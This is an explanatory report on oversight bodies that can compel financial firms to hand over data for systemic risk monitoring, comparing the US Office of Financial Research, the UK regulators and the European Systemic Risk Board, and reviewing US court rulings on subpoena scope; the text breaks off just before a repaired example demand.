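# Oversight bodies that can compel information from firms to monitor systemic risk

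## What the body is for and the terms needed to discuss it

A systemic risk monitoring body is a public authority that gathers information from many firms to find dangers that no single firm can see. Most of these bodies are in finance. After the 2007–09 financial crisis, the United States created the Office of Financial Research (OFR), a part of the Treasury that can demand data from financial companies, and the European Union created the European Systemic Risk Board. Lawmakers have since begun to give public authorities comparable powers over companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). The designers of such a body must decide which firms it may question, how far it may go to compel answers, what it may do with those answers and who checks its work.

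### Systemic risk

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in some firms or products spreads beyond those who took the risk and damages a whole system. The usual wording in finance comes from *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), a paper for the G20 governments by staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, a bank for central banks) and the Financial Stability Board (FSB, which coordinates national financial authorities). The paper defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption to financial services that is caused by an impairment of all or part of the financial system and has the potential to seriously harm the real economy, meaning households and businesses outside finance. According to EUR-Lex's summary, the regulation that founded the European Systemic Risk Board uses nearly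 the same wording. A stock market crash that leaves people poorer does not meet this definition by itself, but it does if it weakens banks so much that they cut back their lending.

Firms have little reason to deal with this risk on their own, because each weighs its own risk against its own return and does not count the harm its failure would do to others. In September 2022, for example, UK funds that used borrowed money to match the liabilities of pension schemes had to sell government bonds into a falling market, which amplified the fall. According to the FSB's *Leverage in Nonbank Financial Intermediation* (2025), mortgage lenders withdrew products because they could no longer price them, and the bond market recovered only after the central bank intervened. The disruption affected people looking for mortgages, who had no part in the funds' decisions.

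The IMF, BIS and FSB staff named three features that make a firm or market important in this sense: its size, how easily others could take over its services (substitutability), and its links with other firms (interconnectedness). Small firms can also matter if many of them get into distress at the same time. The staff warned against drawing a fixed line between systemic firms and the rest, because a firm that is harmless in good years may set off a loss of confidence in bad ones, and because firms can game criteria that are too exact. A monitoring body therefore needs some information about firms that nobody yet considers dangerous.

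### A fund with five lenders

A hypothetical example shows why the body needs information from many firms at once. Suppose an investment fund has 10 of its own money and borrows 8 from each of five banks, so it owes 40 and holds assets worth 50. Each bank knows only about its own loan and assumes it is the sole lender, so it believes the fund holds assets worth 18. The fund's own money absorbs the first 10 of losses, and the lenders bear any further loss.

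| | What one bank believes | What an authority can add up from three of the banks | The truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund's own money | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Borrowing | 8 | 24 | 40 |
| Assets | 18 | 34 | 50 |
| Fall in prices that uses up the fund's own money | 56% | 29% | 20% |

If prices drop by 30%, each bank expects the fund to still hold 12.6 against a debt of 8, so it sees no cause for alarm. But the fund actually holds 35 against total debts of 40, so the banks together lose 5.

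Damage can spread well before that. Suppose the fund tries to keep its assets at five times its own money, its starting ratio. A 5% fall in prices reduces the assets to 47.5 and the fund's own money to 7.5, a ratio of more than six. To get back to five, the fund must sell assets worth 10, about a fifth of what it holds, and the sale lowers prices for everyone else who owns the same things. The FSB calls this the position liquidation channel, as distinct from the counterparty channel, in which a borrower's default or distress imposes losses directly on its lenders. A bank that believes the fund's assets are 18 would expect the same fall in prices to raise the ratio only from 1.8 to 1.9.

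The sale also hurts a second fund that owns the same assets, even if that fund has never dealt with the first fund or its banks. The FSB describes such indirect exposures as harder to identify and measure than direct ones. A list of loans would not show them, so a monitoring body also has to learn what each fund owns.

Each of the five banks has its own figures right, but only someone who receives all five can calculate the total. A bank could ask the fund about its other debts, but funds guard their positions, and the bank would have to trust the answer. Lenders to Archegos, a family office (a firm that invests one family's wealth) that defaulted in March 2021, had some idea of its total borrowing but, according to BloombergQuint's *Leveraged Blowout*, could not see that it was taking parallel positions at rival firms. Whoever calculates the total must also be able to tell that the five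 borrowers are the same fund. In a workplan on data about nonbanks (financial firms other than banks), the FSB (2025) notes that authorities may have to leave trades out of their analysis because the records lack standard identifiers.

### The regulatory perimeter

Regulators, like banks, often see only part of the financial system. *Fixing financial data to assess systemic risk* (Feldberg, 2020) notes that a large US bank could face half a dozen federal regulators and dozens of state ones. To understand one bank, an examiner needs data on its markets, which a market regulator may hold, and on its biggest borrowers, which other agencies may regulate. Feldberg, a former Office of Financial Research official, says that assessing the whole system requires knowing "who owes what to whom", when they would have to pay, and who would be in trouble if many lenders demanded their money at once.

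The regulatory perimeter separates the firms a regulator has powers over from those it does not. Family offices mostly lie outside it. Hedge funds often file reports, but mostly once a quarter and with long delays. Nonbanks as a whole now hold 51% of global financial assets, according to XBRL International's *FSB annual report flags data gaps as nonbank finance risk rises* (2026). In February 2026 the FSB (2026) was still urging authorities to close data gaps in repo markets, where firms borrow against securities they promise to buy back. Feldberg adds that activity moves over time to wherever regulation is lighter, so a perimeter that covers every important firm today will probably not do so in ten years.

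Even if the fund with five lenders lies outside the perimeter, a body can learn its total borrowing by making the five banks, which lie inside, report their loans borrower by borrower. This works less well when some of the lenders report to a foreign authority. An authority that hears from only three of the five banks, as in the middle column of the table, arrives at 29%, which is closer to the truth than 56% but still makes the fund look safer than it is. The FSB finds this problem is general: authorities can see what a nonbank does in their own country but often lack information on its global exposures. Legal limits on sharing data about named firms make the problem worse, sometimes even between two authorities in the same country.

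### Ways to obtain information, in order of force

Information power is legal authority to make a firm provide data, documents, answers or access. Public authorities also obtain a good deal of information without it.

Voluntary sharing has the least force. It can begin before any law exists, and people may talk more freely when nobody can punish them for their answers. It works worst with a firm that has something to hide, and a willing firm may still be bound by a legal duty of confidentiality. The FSB, whose decisions are not legally binding, began a global collection of data on repo and similar markets in January 2019. By May 2025 only Japan and Mexico were sending data on all of these markets, and Australia and Canada were sending data on repo alone. The participants are public authorities, not firms, and the FSB attributes the delay mainly to technical obstacles and confidentiality law,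 but the case does suggest how slowly a collection can move when nobody has to take part.

A standing report is a form that every covered firm must file on a fixed schedule. It is the natural solution in the case of the fund with five lenders, because all five banks would report the same details for the same date. It also lets officials follow a figure over time. The drawback is that someone has to choose the questions in advance. Feldberg gives the example of the call report, which US banks file six weeks after the end of each quarter. It groups assets into broad categories, such as construction loans for small residential buildings. A loan of 8 to one fund would not be visible in such a total.

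An information request is a one-off demand to a named firm. The term covers both binding and non-binding requests, and a request is binding only where a statute makes it so. It suits an unforeseen question, such as how much a bank has lent to a fund that got into difficulty this week. Officials have to suspect something already and know which firm to ask. A request to one of the five banks would return only the figure 8.

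In an examination, officials inspect a firm's records and systems and question its staff. They can find things the firm has never written down or does not know. Feldberg recalls that during the financial crisis, large banks like Citigroup could not answer simple questions about their company-wide exposure to subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit. Demanding a figure does not help if the firm cannot calculate it, but an examiner can discover that it cannot, and why. Examinations require many skilled people and cover one firm at a time.

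A subpoena is a formal demand that a court can enforce, punishing the firm for contempt if it disobeys the court. It is best reserved for firms that refuse an ordinary request. The power may help even an authority that rarely uses it, because firms that expect a subpoena to follow have a reason to answer the ordinary request. This is plausible but hard to test, since a firm that complies to avoid a subpoena looks the same as one that would have cooperated anyway.

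An authority that runs its own tests can learn things the firm may not know, and it does not have to rely on the firm's measurements. Officials might apply the same hypothetical fall in prices to every bank's holdings at once, or give an AI model a series of tasks and record what it does. Testing an AI model requires more access than any demand for documents, because the firm must let outsiders use the model, and it requires staff who can design a good test.

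A more forceful power is not always more useful. A standing report is near the bottom of the scale of force, but it exposes the fund's true debts, which a subpoena to a single bank does not. When a firm misreports, however, a subpoena is more useful than a standing report.

### Supervision, monitoring and review

A firm's primary regulator supervises it directly and can order it to change. A monitoring body gathers data across firms to watch for systemic risk, and may have no power to make rules. An independent reviewer is a body outside the regulator that judges how well the regulator does its job. In the case of the fund, the supervisor of one bank asks whether that bank could bear the loss of its 8. The monitoring body asks who else has lent to the fund. The reviewer later asks whether officials had the figures and what they did about them.

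One body may do more than one of these jobs. After the crisis, some observers wanted a dedicated systemic risk regulator for the United States. Congress instead put the heads of the existing regulators on a Financial Stability Oversight Council under the Treasury Secretary, with the OFR to collect data for it. *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) states that neither is a regulator. When the council finds a threat, it generally recommends that a member agency act. In the fund example, such a council could learn of the debt of 40 but would still have to persuade the banks' regulators to act.

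That is the main argument for combining monitoring with supervision. Supervisors also know their firms and already hold much of the data. But a supervisor that monitored the whole system would have to report on risks that its own supervision had let through. Agencies also guard their territory. Feldberg cites a remark by Randy Quarles, then a Federal Reserve governor, that the more data agencies share, the more people will have opinions at odds with those of the officials in charge. Quarles was describing how bureaucracies behave, but a separate monitoring body is meant to provide such independent opinions. Combining review with monitoring or supervision is much harder to defend, because officials would be judging their own work.

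### Two meanings of "model"

Finance and AI use the word "model" for different things. In finance, a risk model is a formula or program that a firm uses to estimate its own possible losses. US bank regulators use a wider definition. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2011. It covers complex quantitative methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic. It also excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because the regulators consider both new and fast-changing. They set no penalty for ignoring the guidance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026)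 that the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use AI.

An AI model is a trained system whose behaviour or use may cause harm. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models, though each law or proposal defines the term differently.

Model-level risk is the risk attached to a single model, and its meaning varies by field. For a risk model, it is the risk that the model is wrong or misused, so that a firm acts on a bad estimate and loses money. The Federal Reserve's guidance adds that a sound model with accurate output can still be very risky in the wrong application, and that several models can go wrong together if they share assumptions or data. The five banks illustrate the second point, although their calculation is too simple to count as a model under the guidance. All five divide 10 by 18 correctly but assume that there is one lender. A bank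 that followed the guidance closely could look for shared assumptions among its own models, but it could not discover that its four rivals had made the same mistake.

For an AI model, model-level risk is the harm that the model could do. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the definitions in EU law, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. An accurate AI model can still be dangerous, for instance if it gives a correct answer to someone who wants to build a weapon. The term "risk model" refers instead to a tool for measuring danger. "Systemic risk" also has a different meaning in finance, where it concerns what passes from firm to firm, than in the EU AI Act, which ties it to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so that a single model can carry it.

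### The kinds of evidence

Eight kinds of evidence bear on how to design such a body. The first two are statutes, which set what officials may demand, and court rulings, which settle what the statutes mean when a firm refuses. Inquiries into past crises record, with the benefit of hindsight, what regulators could not see, and operating records from 2010 to 2026 show how officials used their powers afterwards. The next two are tests of the risk figures that firms report and reviews of the regulators themselves. The last two are the most recent and concern AI. They are the first uses of information powers on AI developers and tests of how well anyone can measure the risk of an AI model.

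## What the statutes allow financial stability bodies to demand

In 2010 the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union each created new ways to collect data on systemic risk. Congress set up an office that can question financial firms directly. The UK Parliament extended the powers of the existing supervisor. The EU set up a board that has to ask other authorities for data. The wording of these laws determines which loans to the fund with five lenders an official could find out about, and how quickly.

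### The Office of Financial Research

The OFR's powers come from the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that overhauled US financial regulation after the crisis. The official text is in govinfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, mostly in sections 5343 and 5344. Under section 5344, the OFR may require "periodic and other reports from any financial company" to assess whether the company, or an activity or market in which it takes part, threatens US financial stability. The OFR could therefore ask a sound bank about its loans to the fund, because the bank takes part in the market for such loans. Officials do not have to suspect the firm or believe that a threat exists, because the purpose of the report is to find out whether one does.

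The term "financial company" covers insured banks and insurance companies. According to the text of section 5381 on FindLaw, it also covers any company formed under US federal or state law that is a bank holding company (a company that owns a bank), a nonbank supervised by the Federal Reserve, or a business that gets at least 85% of its revenue from financial activities. A manufacturer that earns 40% of its revenue from lending falls outside the definition, though its lending subsidiary might qualify on its own. The definition sets no minimum size and includes unsupervised companies. A hedge fund formed in Delaware probably counts, but one formed in the Cayman Islands does not. The definition also excludes Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the housing finance companies at the centre of the crisis, so the OFR depends on their regulator for data about them.

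Suppose the OFR wants one of the five banks to report its loan of 8. Before it requires a report from a firm that another agency regulates, the OFR must coordinate with that agency and, "whenever possible", rely on information the agency already has. If the agency does not have the figure, the OFR can ask the bank. If the bank refuses, the OFR can issue a subpoena, but only after its Director finds in writing that the OFR needs the data to do its job and has coordinated with the bank's primary regulator. The Director must sign the subpoena and designate someone to deliver it. If the bank still refuses, the OFR can ask a federal district court to order it to comply. Case law determines how closely the judge examines the demand. The court can punish the bank for contempt only if the bank disobeys the court's order.

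The Director can make the finding without a Council vote or the Treasury Secretary's approval, so the procedure is less of an obstacle than it may seem, though it does create a record that a judge can read. Section 5343 sets no fine for ignoring the OFR's request or its subpoena, so a bank could refuse both before it risked a penalty under that section.

The subpoena also covers only data, so the OFR cannot use it to question an executive under oath or inspect a firm's computer systems. This would have been a handicap during the crisis with a bank like Citigroup, which did not have the figure to hand over.

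Congress made the collection of one kind of data mandatory. The OFR "shall collect" data on financial transactions and positions, on a schedule that the Director sets in consultation with the Council. Position data, as defined in govinfo's text, covers the financial assets and liabilities on a company's balance sheet, identifies the other party to each contract, and includes both the company's own valuation and enough detail for someone else to make an independent one. With such data from all five banks, the OFR could add up the loans to the fund and value them without relying on the banks' own estimates.

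### Collecting data by regulation

The OFR can also issue a regulation that requires a whole class of firms to report. Section 5343 allows such rules only to the extent necessary for three of the OFR's duties: collecting data for the Council, standardising it, and helping the Council's member agencies decide what types and formats of data to collect. The OFR must consult the Treasury Secretary, who chairs the Council, and US agencies normally have to publish a draft rule and consider public comments on it. This takes months at best, but once the rule is in force, every covered firm must answer the same question. Officials don't have to negotiate with the five banks one by one or know which banks to ask.

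The law does not make clear how the OFR's regulations and subpoenas fit together. Section 5344 directs the OFR to issue regulations on the type and scope of the data it collects. A firm that received a one-off demand on a subject that no regulation covered might argue that the OFR should have issued a regulation first. The OFR could reply that the subpoena clause requires only a finding and coordination. Both readings seem reasonable.

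The procedure for standardising data is slower. Member agencies are supposed to implement the OFR's regulations on data formats. If an agency has not done so after three years, the OFR may apply the regulation itself to the firms that the agency oversees. But the agency keeps any power it has under other laws to collect data in whatever format it likes. An agency that prefers its own forms could therefore decline to adopt the new formats for three years and then continue to use its own alongside them. Congress seems to have wanted common formats without taking control of data away from the regulators. The OFR must also publish reference databases of financial companies and instruments, which should make it easier to see when several banks have lent to the same fund.

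### The Director's independence

The OFR is part of the Treasury, but Congress gave its Director some independence from the rest of the government. The President appoints the Director, with the Senate's consent, to a six-year term. The Director has "sole discretion" over how to use the OFR's powers and may not run a financial regulator at the same time.

The Director also testifies every year before the Senate and House committees that deal with banking, and no officer or agency may require the Director to submit that testimony for prior approval, comment or review. This lets the Director give Congress a warning that the Treasury does not welcome. The testimony must state that the views are the Director's own and not necessarily the President's. The ban on required prior review covers testimony to Congress but does not mention the OFR's annual report or research papers.

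This protection is limited. The Director must consult the Treasury Secretary on the budget and staffing. The Congressional Research Service notes that the law protects the heads of some regulators from dismissal without cause, but not the Director. A President who disliked the Director's testimony could not edit it but could replace the Director.

### The Financial Stability Oversight Council

Section 5322 gives the Council its own power to collect information, which it exercises through the OFR. It may require reports from any bank holding company or nonbank financial company, for the same purpose and with the same duty to coordinate. Its power reaches further abroad than the OFR's because its definition of a nonbank financial company, as FindLaw reproduces it, includes foreign companies. Before the Council required a report from the fund in the Cayman Islands, the OFR would have to consult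 the fund's home regulator where appropriate and use whatever information that regulator already collects. The OFR's subpoena power, however, covers only a "financial company", which under the OFR's definition must be American. On a plain reading, the Council could order the fund to report, but the OFR could not subpoena it if it refused.

The Council may also request data from its member agencies, and the statute's text on govinfo authorises them to provide it "notwithstanding any other provision of law". An agency therefore cannot refuse on the ground that another statute makes the data secret. But because the text does not plainly order agencies to share, an agency that wanted to withhold its data would have a legal argument for doing so.

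If the Council cannot tell from reports, talks with management and public information whether a US nonbank threatens financial stability, it may ask the Federal Reserve to examine the company. The examiners may consider only whether the Federal Reserve should supervise it. This partly makes up for the OFR's lack of examiners, but only for companies that the Council is already considering for supervision.

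Under section 5326 (govinfo text), the Council can also require the largest firms to submit certified reports on their financial condition, their systems for controlling risk, and how much their activities could disrupt financial markets in bad conditions. This applies to bank holding companies with at least $250 billion in assets, a threshold Congress raised from $50 billion in 2018, and to nonbanks that the Federal Reserve supervises. The Council placed four nonbanks under that supervision, but the Congressional Research Service records that all four had left it by 2018, and none is under it now.

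### The UK regulators

The United Kingdom has no separate office like the OFR. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises banks and insurers and collects data on the stability of the system. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises markets and how firms treat their customers. Under section 165 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, either regulator may require an authorised firm, meaning one licensed to do financial business, by written notice to provide information or documents. The regulator must reasonably need the material for its work under the Act. The PRA may also use the power to obtain material that the Bank of England needs to protect financial stability. An official with written authorisation can require the firm to provide the material without delay. Section 165 also applies to people and companies linked to the firm,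 such as its controllers and other members of its group.

Parliament added section 165A in 2010 to reach people without a licence. It covers the owners and managers of certain investment funds, companies that provide services to authorised firms, and others that the Treasury names by order. A fund can qualify because its assets are traded in the United Kingdom, wherever the fund was formed, so the fund in the Cayman Islands could fall within the British power even though it is outside the OFR's. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *The financial stability information power* (2014), the PRA must think the information is, or might be, relevant to financial stability.

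The test is stricter for service providers. Under the Act's *Part XI Information Gathering and Investigations*, the PRA must believe that the service, or a failure to provide it, poses or would probably pose a serious threat to the country's financial stability. A company that runs the payment systems of several large banks might meet that test. The OFR could not demand information from such a company, because most of the company's revenue would come from technology.

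The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) must normally warn the recipient before using section 165A, give its reasons and allow time for a reply, but it can skip this step if it needs the information without delay. The Act also requires a published policy on the use of the power. The Treasury must approve this policy, as it did the one in the PRA's *Gathering financial stability information* (2010). The PRA may use a similar power at the request of a foreign authority, according to its *Financial Stability and Market Confidence Sourcebook*. This could help the authority that hears from only three of the five banks, if the other two are British.

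UK law includes both a power and a duty to gather information. Under section 250 of the Banking Act 2009, as reproduced in Better Regulation's *250. Information* (2013), the PRA "shall collect" information that it thinks is or may be relevant to financial stability, through sections 165 and 165A or in any other way.

When a firm itself does not know the answer to a question, either regulator can use section 166 to require a report from a "skilled person", such as an accountant or a specialist in risk models. The firm may appoint someone whom the regulator has nominated or approved, or the regulator may make the appointment itself. The firm pays in both cases. The expert can provide skills that the regulator's own staff lack and build a calculation that the firm never made. Because the expert may hope to win other work from the same industry, the regulator has a reason to control the choice.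 Like an examination, a skilled person's report covers one firm at a time.

A firm that refuses to comply can face contempt sooner than in the United States, because the court does not first have to order it to comply. Under section 177, the regulator reports the refusal to a court, which may punish it as contempt if the firm has no reasonable excuse. The same section makes it a crime to give false information knowingly or recklessly. American prosecutors can rely on a general law against lying to federal officials.

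### The European Systemic Risk Board

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) gets information through other authorities and cannot demand it from a bank or fund. These authorities include national supervisors, central banks and the three European Supervisory Authorities (for banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets). Article 15 of *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) obliges them to provide the information the ESRB needs. By contrast, Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act give the European Commission direct powers over AI developers.

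The ESRB must first take account of existing European statistics. It may then ask the European Supervisory Authorities, normally for totals that do not identify any institution. If the data is not available in time, it may turn to the central banks, national supervisors and national statistics offices, and finally to the member state concerned.

Totals would not help much with the fund and its five lenders, because a figure for bank lending to all investment funds includes the debt of 40 but does not show that a single fund owes it. To get data on individual institutions, the ESRB must explain why the data on each one is systemically relevant and necessary in current market conditions. It may need the data to know that, so it would struggle to write a convincing request unless it had already heard a rumour about the fund.

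For supervisory data on individual firms, the ESRB must also consult the relevant European Supervisory Authority, which can send the request back if it considers it unjustified or disproportionate. Once the ESRB has supplied more justification, the holders of the data must hand it over if they have legal access to it. The consultation can slow a request but apparently cannot block it. The legal access condition matters more, because the ESRB can obtain only data that the authorities it asks can legally access. If no national authority has the right to see a fund's positions, the ESRB cannot see them either.

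The ESRB can also require governments and regulators, rather than firms, to explain their actions. When it sends a recommendation to a national authority, the authority must report its response and justify any inaction to the ESRB, the European Parliament, the Council of the EU (which represents the member states) and the Commission.

### The four compared

| | OFR | US Council | UK regulators | ESRB |
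|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be asked | US companies that are mainly financial, insured banks and insurers | Bank holding companies and nonbank financial companies, including foreign ones; member agencies | Authorised firms and their connections; for stability purposes, also some fund owners and managers, and service providers | Other public authorities |
| Purpose | Assess threats to US financial stability | The same | Work under the Act (section 165); information that might matter to UK financial stability (section 165A) | Prevent or reduce systemic risk in the EU |
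| What must happen first | Coordination with the firm's regulator; a written finding before a subpoena | Coordination through the OFR; consultation with foreign regulators where appropriate | Written notice; under section 165A, usually a warning and time to reply | A check of existing statistics; for individual firms, a reasoned request |
| Penalty | Contempt, after the firm disobeys a court order | None of its own; the OFR can subpoena US firms | Contempt for refusal without reasonable excuse; criminal liability for false answers | None for firms |
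| Confidentiality | Duty to protect the data; one-year bar on industry jobs for staff who saw it | Duty to protect the data | Disclosure without consent is a crime, with exceptions | Professional secrecy; normally only totals may leave |
| Sharing with other agencies | Council, its member agencies and the Bureau of Economic Analysis | Receives data from the OFR and member agencies | Through exceptions that the Treasury sets in regulations | Authorities that already have a right to the data |
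| Funding | Levy on the largest banks | The OFR pays its expenses | Fees from firms | The European Central Bank |

### Burden against delay

The US and EU laws both require officials to check for existing data before requesting more. This makes sense because a bank that files the same loans in two formats pays for reporting twice, and if the two versions disagree, officials have to work out which is right. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2088* (2025) calls this the "report once" principle and extends it by requiring the ESRB to share its data on request with authorities that have a right to collect the same information.

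Coordinating with other agencies takes time, and their existing data is sometimes not good enough. For example, a bank's regulator could truthfully tell the OFR that it already has the bank's lending totals from the call report, and the OFR would have to explain why totals are not enough. The Dodd-Frank Act sets no deadline for coordination and does not define when relying on another agency's data is impossible. When UK pension funds were selling bonds in September 2022, even a few days' delay mattered, and a body with the OFR's procedure could have acted in time only if the other agencies had cooperated at once.

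UK law avoids much of this delay because the supervisor itself requests the information. The PRA does not need to consult another agency about a bank it supervises, and in an emergency it can skip the warning that section 165A normally requires. The drawback is that the PRA may have to report on its own failures as a supervisor.

The laws also require more justification for demands further removed from ordinary supervision. In the United Kingdom, an authorised firm accepted regulation in exchange for its licence, so the regulator only has to reasonably need the information. A service provider made no such bargain, so the PRA must point to a serious threat. The ESRB has to justify a request for a single firm's figures but not a request for totals. These limits are sensible, but they make it hard to find a danger in a firm that nobody has thought about.

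### Secrecy and sharing

A firm that hands over its positions fears that a competitor will see them and that another agency will use them against it. US law deals mostly with the first fear. The Council, the OFR and the member agencies must keep the data confidential. Staff who have seen transaction or position data may not work for or advise any financial company for a year, even one that does not report to the OFR. The Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records, still applies, but one of its exceptions covers confidential business information. The Dodd-Frank Act also says that a firm does not lose any legal privilege by submitting data. Without that clause, a bank might resist giving the OFR a document for fear that it would later turn up in a lawsuit.

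The Act does much less to ease the second fear. The OFR must share its data with the member agencies as far as they need it for their work, so a bank's answers can reach its own supervisor. Firms might be franker with a body that could not pass anything on, but the OFR cannot make a bank change what it does, so a warning that never reached the supervisor would be useless. Outside the member agencies, only the Bureau of Economic Analysis, a statistics agency, can receive OFR data without the Council's permission.

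Sections 348 and 352 of the British Act make it a crime to disclose confidential information without the consent of the people who provided it and the people it is about. The main exceptions let public authorities share information to do their jobs. The EU is strictest about identifying firms. Under Article 8 of the EU regulation, confidential information may normally leave the ESRB only as totals or summaries, and officials must keep it secret even after they leave their posts. The 2025 amendment allows more sharing, but mainly with authorities that could already have collected the data themselves. This reduces duplicate filing. Researchers and firms may receive anonymised data. The ESRB must report to the Commission by November 2027 on the legal obstacles that still prevent it from sharing information.

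### Who pays

Congress does not vote the OFR an annual budget, which is unusual for a part of the Treasury. The Federal Reserve paid its costs for the first two years. Since then, under section 5345, the Treasury Secretary has collected a levy from bank holding companies with assets of at least $250 billion and from any nonbanks that the Federal Reserve supervises. The levy must equal the OFR's total expenses, and by law the money is not government money. According to the Office of Financial Research's *Treasury's Assessment Program*, those expenses include the Council's costs and some of what the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation spends preparing to wind up failing firms.

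Because the OFR is self-funded, a committee in Congress cannot quietly cut its budget in the yearly spending round. Elected politicians therefore have less control over its spending, and the Congressional Research Service reports a long debate in Congress over whether to move it to ordinary funding. Congress can also still change the law. In 2025 the House passed a version of the budget bill that would have abolished the OFR or cut off its funding, although the final law left that provision out. The levy also falls on a small group. The largest banks pay for the OFR to monitor other firms, including hedge funds, which may have to report to it but do not pay the levy. The banks do benefit when someone notices a dangerous borrower that they share.

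The British regulators charge fees to the firms they oversee. The ESRB relies for its staff and money on the European Central Bank, whose President also chairs the ESRB. According to an ESRB (2015) decision on collecting data, the central bank also provides statistical support. This arrangement is cheap and gives the ESRB access to a lot of expertise, but it ties the ESRB to an institution it may have to warn.

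These laws do not show whether officials use the powers they are given. Section 5343, for example, lets the Director of the OFR sign a subpoena but does not show whether any Director has done so. Even where the OFR has a duty to collect transaction and position data, the Director sets the schedule, so an OFR that had collected very little might still claim to be obeying the law.

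## What courts have allowed and refused

If a bank ignores an OFR subpoena, a federal judge decides whether the bank must comply. The Dodd-Frank Act contains little guidance on how to decide. Courts have developed the standards over a century of disputes between firms and other agencies, mainly the tax authorities and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. None of the rulings discussed here concerns a body that only monitors, so a judge would have to reason by analogy.

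The rulings are also an unrepresentative sample. Most firms comply or negotiate a narrower demand, and a dispute reaches judgment only when both sides think it is worth litigating. Firms that answer late or provide as little as they can get away with don't appear in the law reports. Case law therefore shows how far an agency can go when a firm fights a demand, but almost nothing about the quality of the answers other firms give.

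### The scope of a demand

American courts were at first hostile to broad demands. In FTC v. American Tobacco (1924), the FTC wanted to inspect and copy tobacco companies' accounts, contracts and correspondence for an investigation the Senate had requested, according to the text on FindLaw. The U.S. Supreme Court refused. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that he would be reluctant to believe that Congress had authorised "fishing expeditions into private papers". He was interpreting the FTC's statute, and he left open whether Congress could grant such a power. In Jones v. SEC (1936), the Court went further and compared an investigation without specified grounds to a search warrant without specific facts. Under that reasoning, the OFR could demand almost no information from a sound bank.

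The Court changed course in Oklahoma Press v. Walling (1946). The official in charge of federal wage law had demanded records from newspaper publishers to find out whether the law covered them and whether they had broken it. The publishers argued that he first had to prove it covered them, but the Court disagreed. It reasoned that a subpoena for company records is not a physical search, so officials do not need evidence of a violation, only authority from Congress and a demand that is relevant and not too broad. The ruling helps a monitoring body when it is unclear which firms it covers. For example, a company that claims to get only 80% of its revenue from finance, below the OFR's 85% threshold, probably could not withhold the accounts that would show whether the claim is true.

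Courts still apply the test the U.S. Supreme Court set in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The FTC had ordered twenty salt producers to stop certain pricing practices, and the producers had filed reports showing that they had complied. More than four years later, without any evidence of a new violation, the FTC demanded a complete statement of their prices and terms of sale since the start of 1944. Some producers sent satisfactory reports, but Morton Salt and International Salt replied that they were obeying the order and doubted the FTC's power to ask for more. The government sued both companies for the reports and for $100 a day from each until it filed.

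The companies won in two lower courts and lost in the Supreme Court. Justice Robert Jackson was willing to assume that the FTC was on a fishing expedition. He explained that courts cannot fish because they exist to settle disputes, but that Congress sets up agencies to find things out. He compared an agency to a grand jury, a panel of citizens that investigates possible crimes and may do so "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. Under the opinion, a demand is lawful if it meets three conditions:

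1. The inquiry is within the agency's authority.
2. The demand is not too indefinite.
3. The information is reasonably relevant.

Jackson added that an agency does not lose a power by leaving it unused, which would help the OFR if it issued its first subpoena many years after 2010. He also said that courts may expect a firm to raise its objections with the agency before telling a judge that a demand is excessive. Morton Salt had never asked the FTC to narrow its demand, so the Court did not consider whether complying would cost too much. This rule pushes disputes into private negotiation, which is one reason so few produce a ruling.

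A bank could argue that Morton Salt does not protect the OFR, because Jackson was writing about agencies that enforce the law and the OFR enforces no rules of conduct for banks. But the salt companies accepted that the FTC could require reports for general economic surveys, and objected to the use of such reports in enforcement. A monitoring body's work is closer to a survey than to enforcement, which weakens the bank's argument.

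In United States v. Powell (1964), the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) wanted to re-examine a company's 1958 and 1959 returns after the usual time limit for reopening them had passed. Only fraud would lift the limit, and the company's president insisted that the IRS first show grounds for suspecting it. The Court required only a legitimate purpose and a relevant request, plus two new conditions: the IRS must not already have the information, and it must have followed its own required procedures. A firm can still defeat a demand by showing that officials are abusing the court's process, for example to harass it or to force it to settle another dispute. In United States v. Clarke (2014), the Court let taxpayers question officials about their motives only if they can point to specific facts that plausibly suggest bad faith.

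A body that writes down its purpose and checks for existing data before sending a demand has most of the evidence it would need under Powell. The OFR's subpoena procedure requires both steps, so the coordination that slows the OFR down would also help it in court.

Two later rulings affect how a judge would apply these tests. In McLane v. EEOC (2017), a dispute over an employment regulator's subpoena, the Court told appeals courts to defer to the trial judge's decision on whether to enforce. The trial judge will therefore usually settle the matter, which saves time. In Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024), the Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, which affects the first condition in Morton Salt. If a bank argued that the OFR must issue a regulation on a subject before it can send a subpoena, the judge would choose the best reading of the Dodd-Frank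 Act without giving the OFR's view special deference.

### A demand that fails and its repair

Suppose the OFR has heard that investment funds are borrowing heavily, and drafts this demand to one of the five banks that lent to the fund in the earlier example:

> Provide all documents and communications relating to risk, lending or market conditions from 1 January 2010 to the present, and any other information that may interest this Office, within five days.

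The draft fails all three conditions. The phrase "any other information" has no link to financial stability and would take in staff medical files, which are beyond the OFR's authority. "Relating to risk" describes almost everything a bank writes, so the bank could not tell when it had finished, and most of sixteen years of messages would be irrelevant to who is lending to funds today. A judge might trim the demand instead of rejecting it outright, but by then the OFR would have lost weeks. The repaired version reads:

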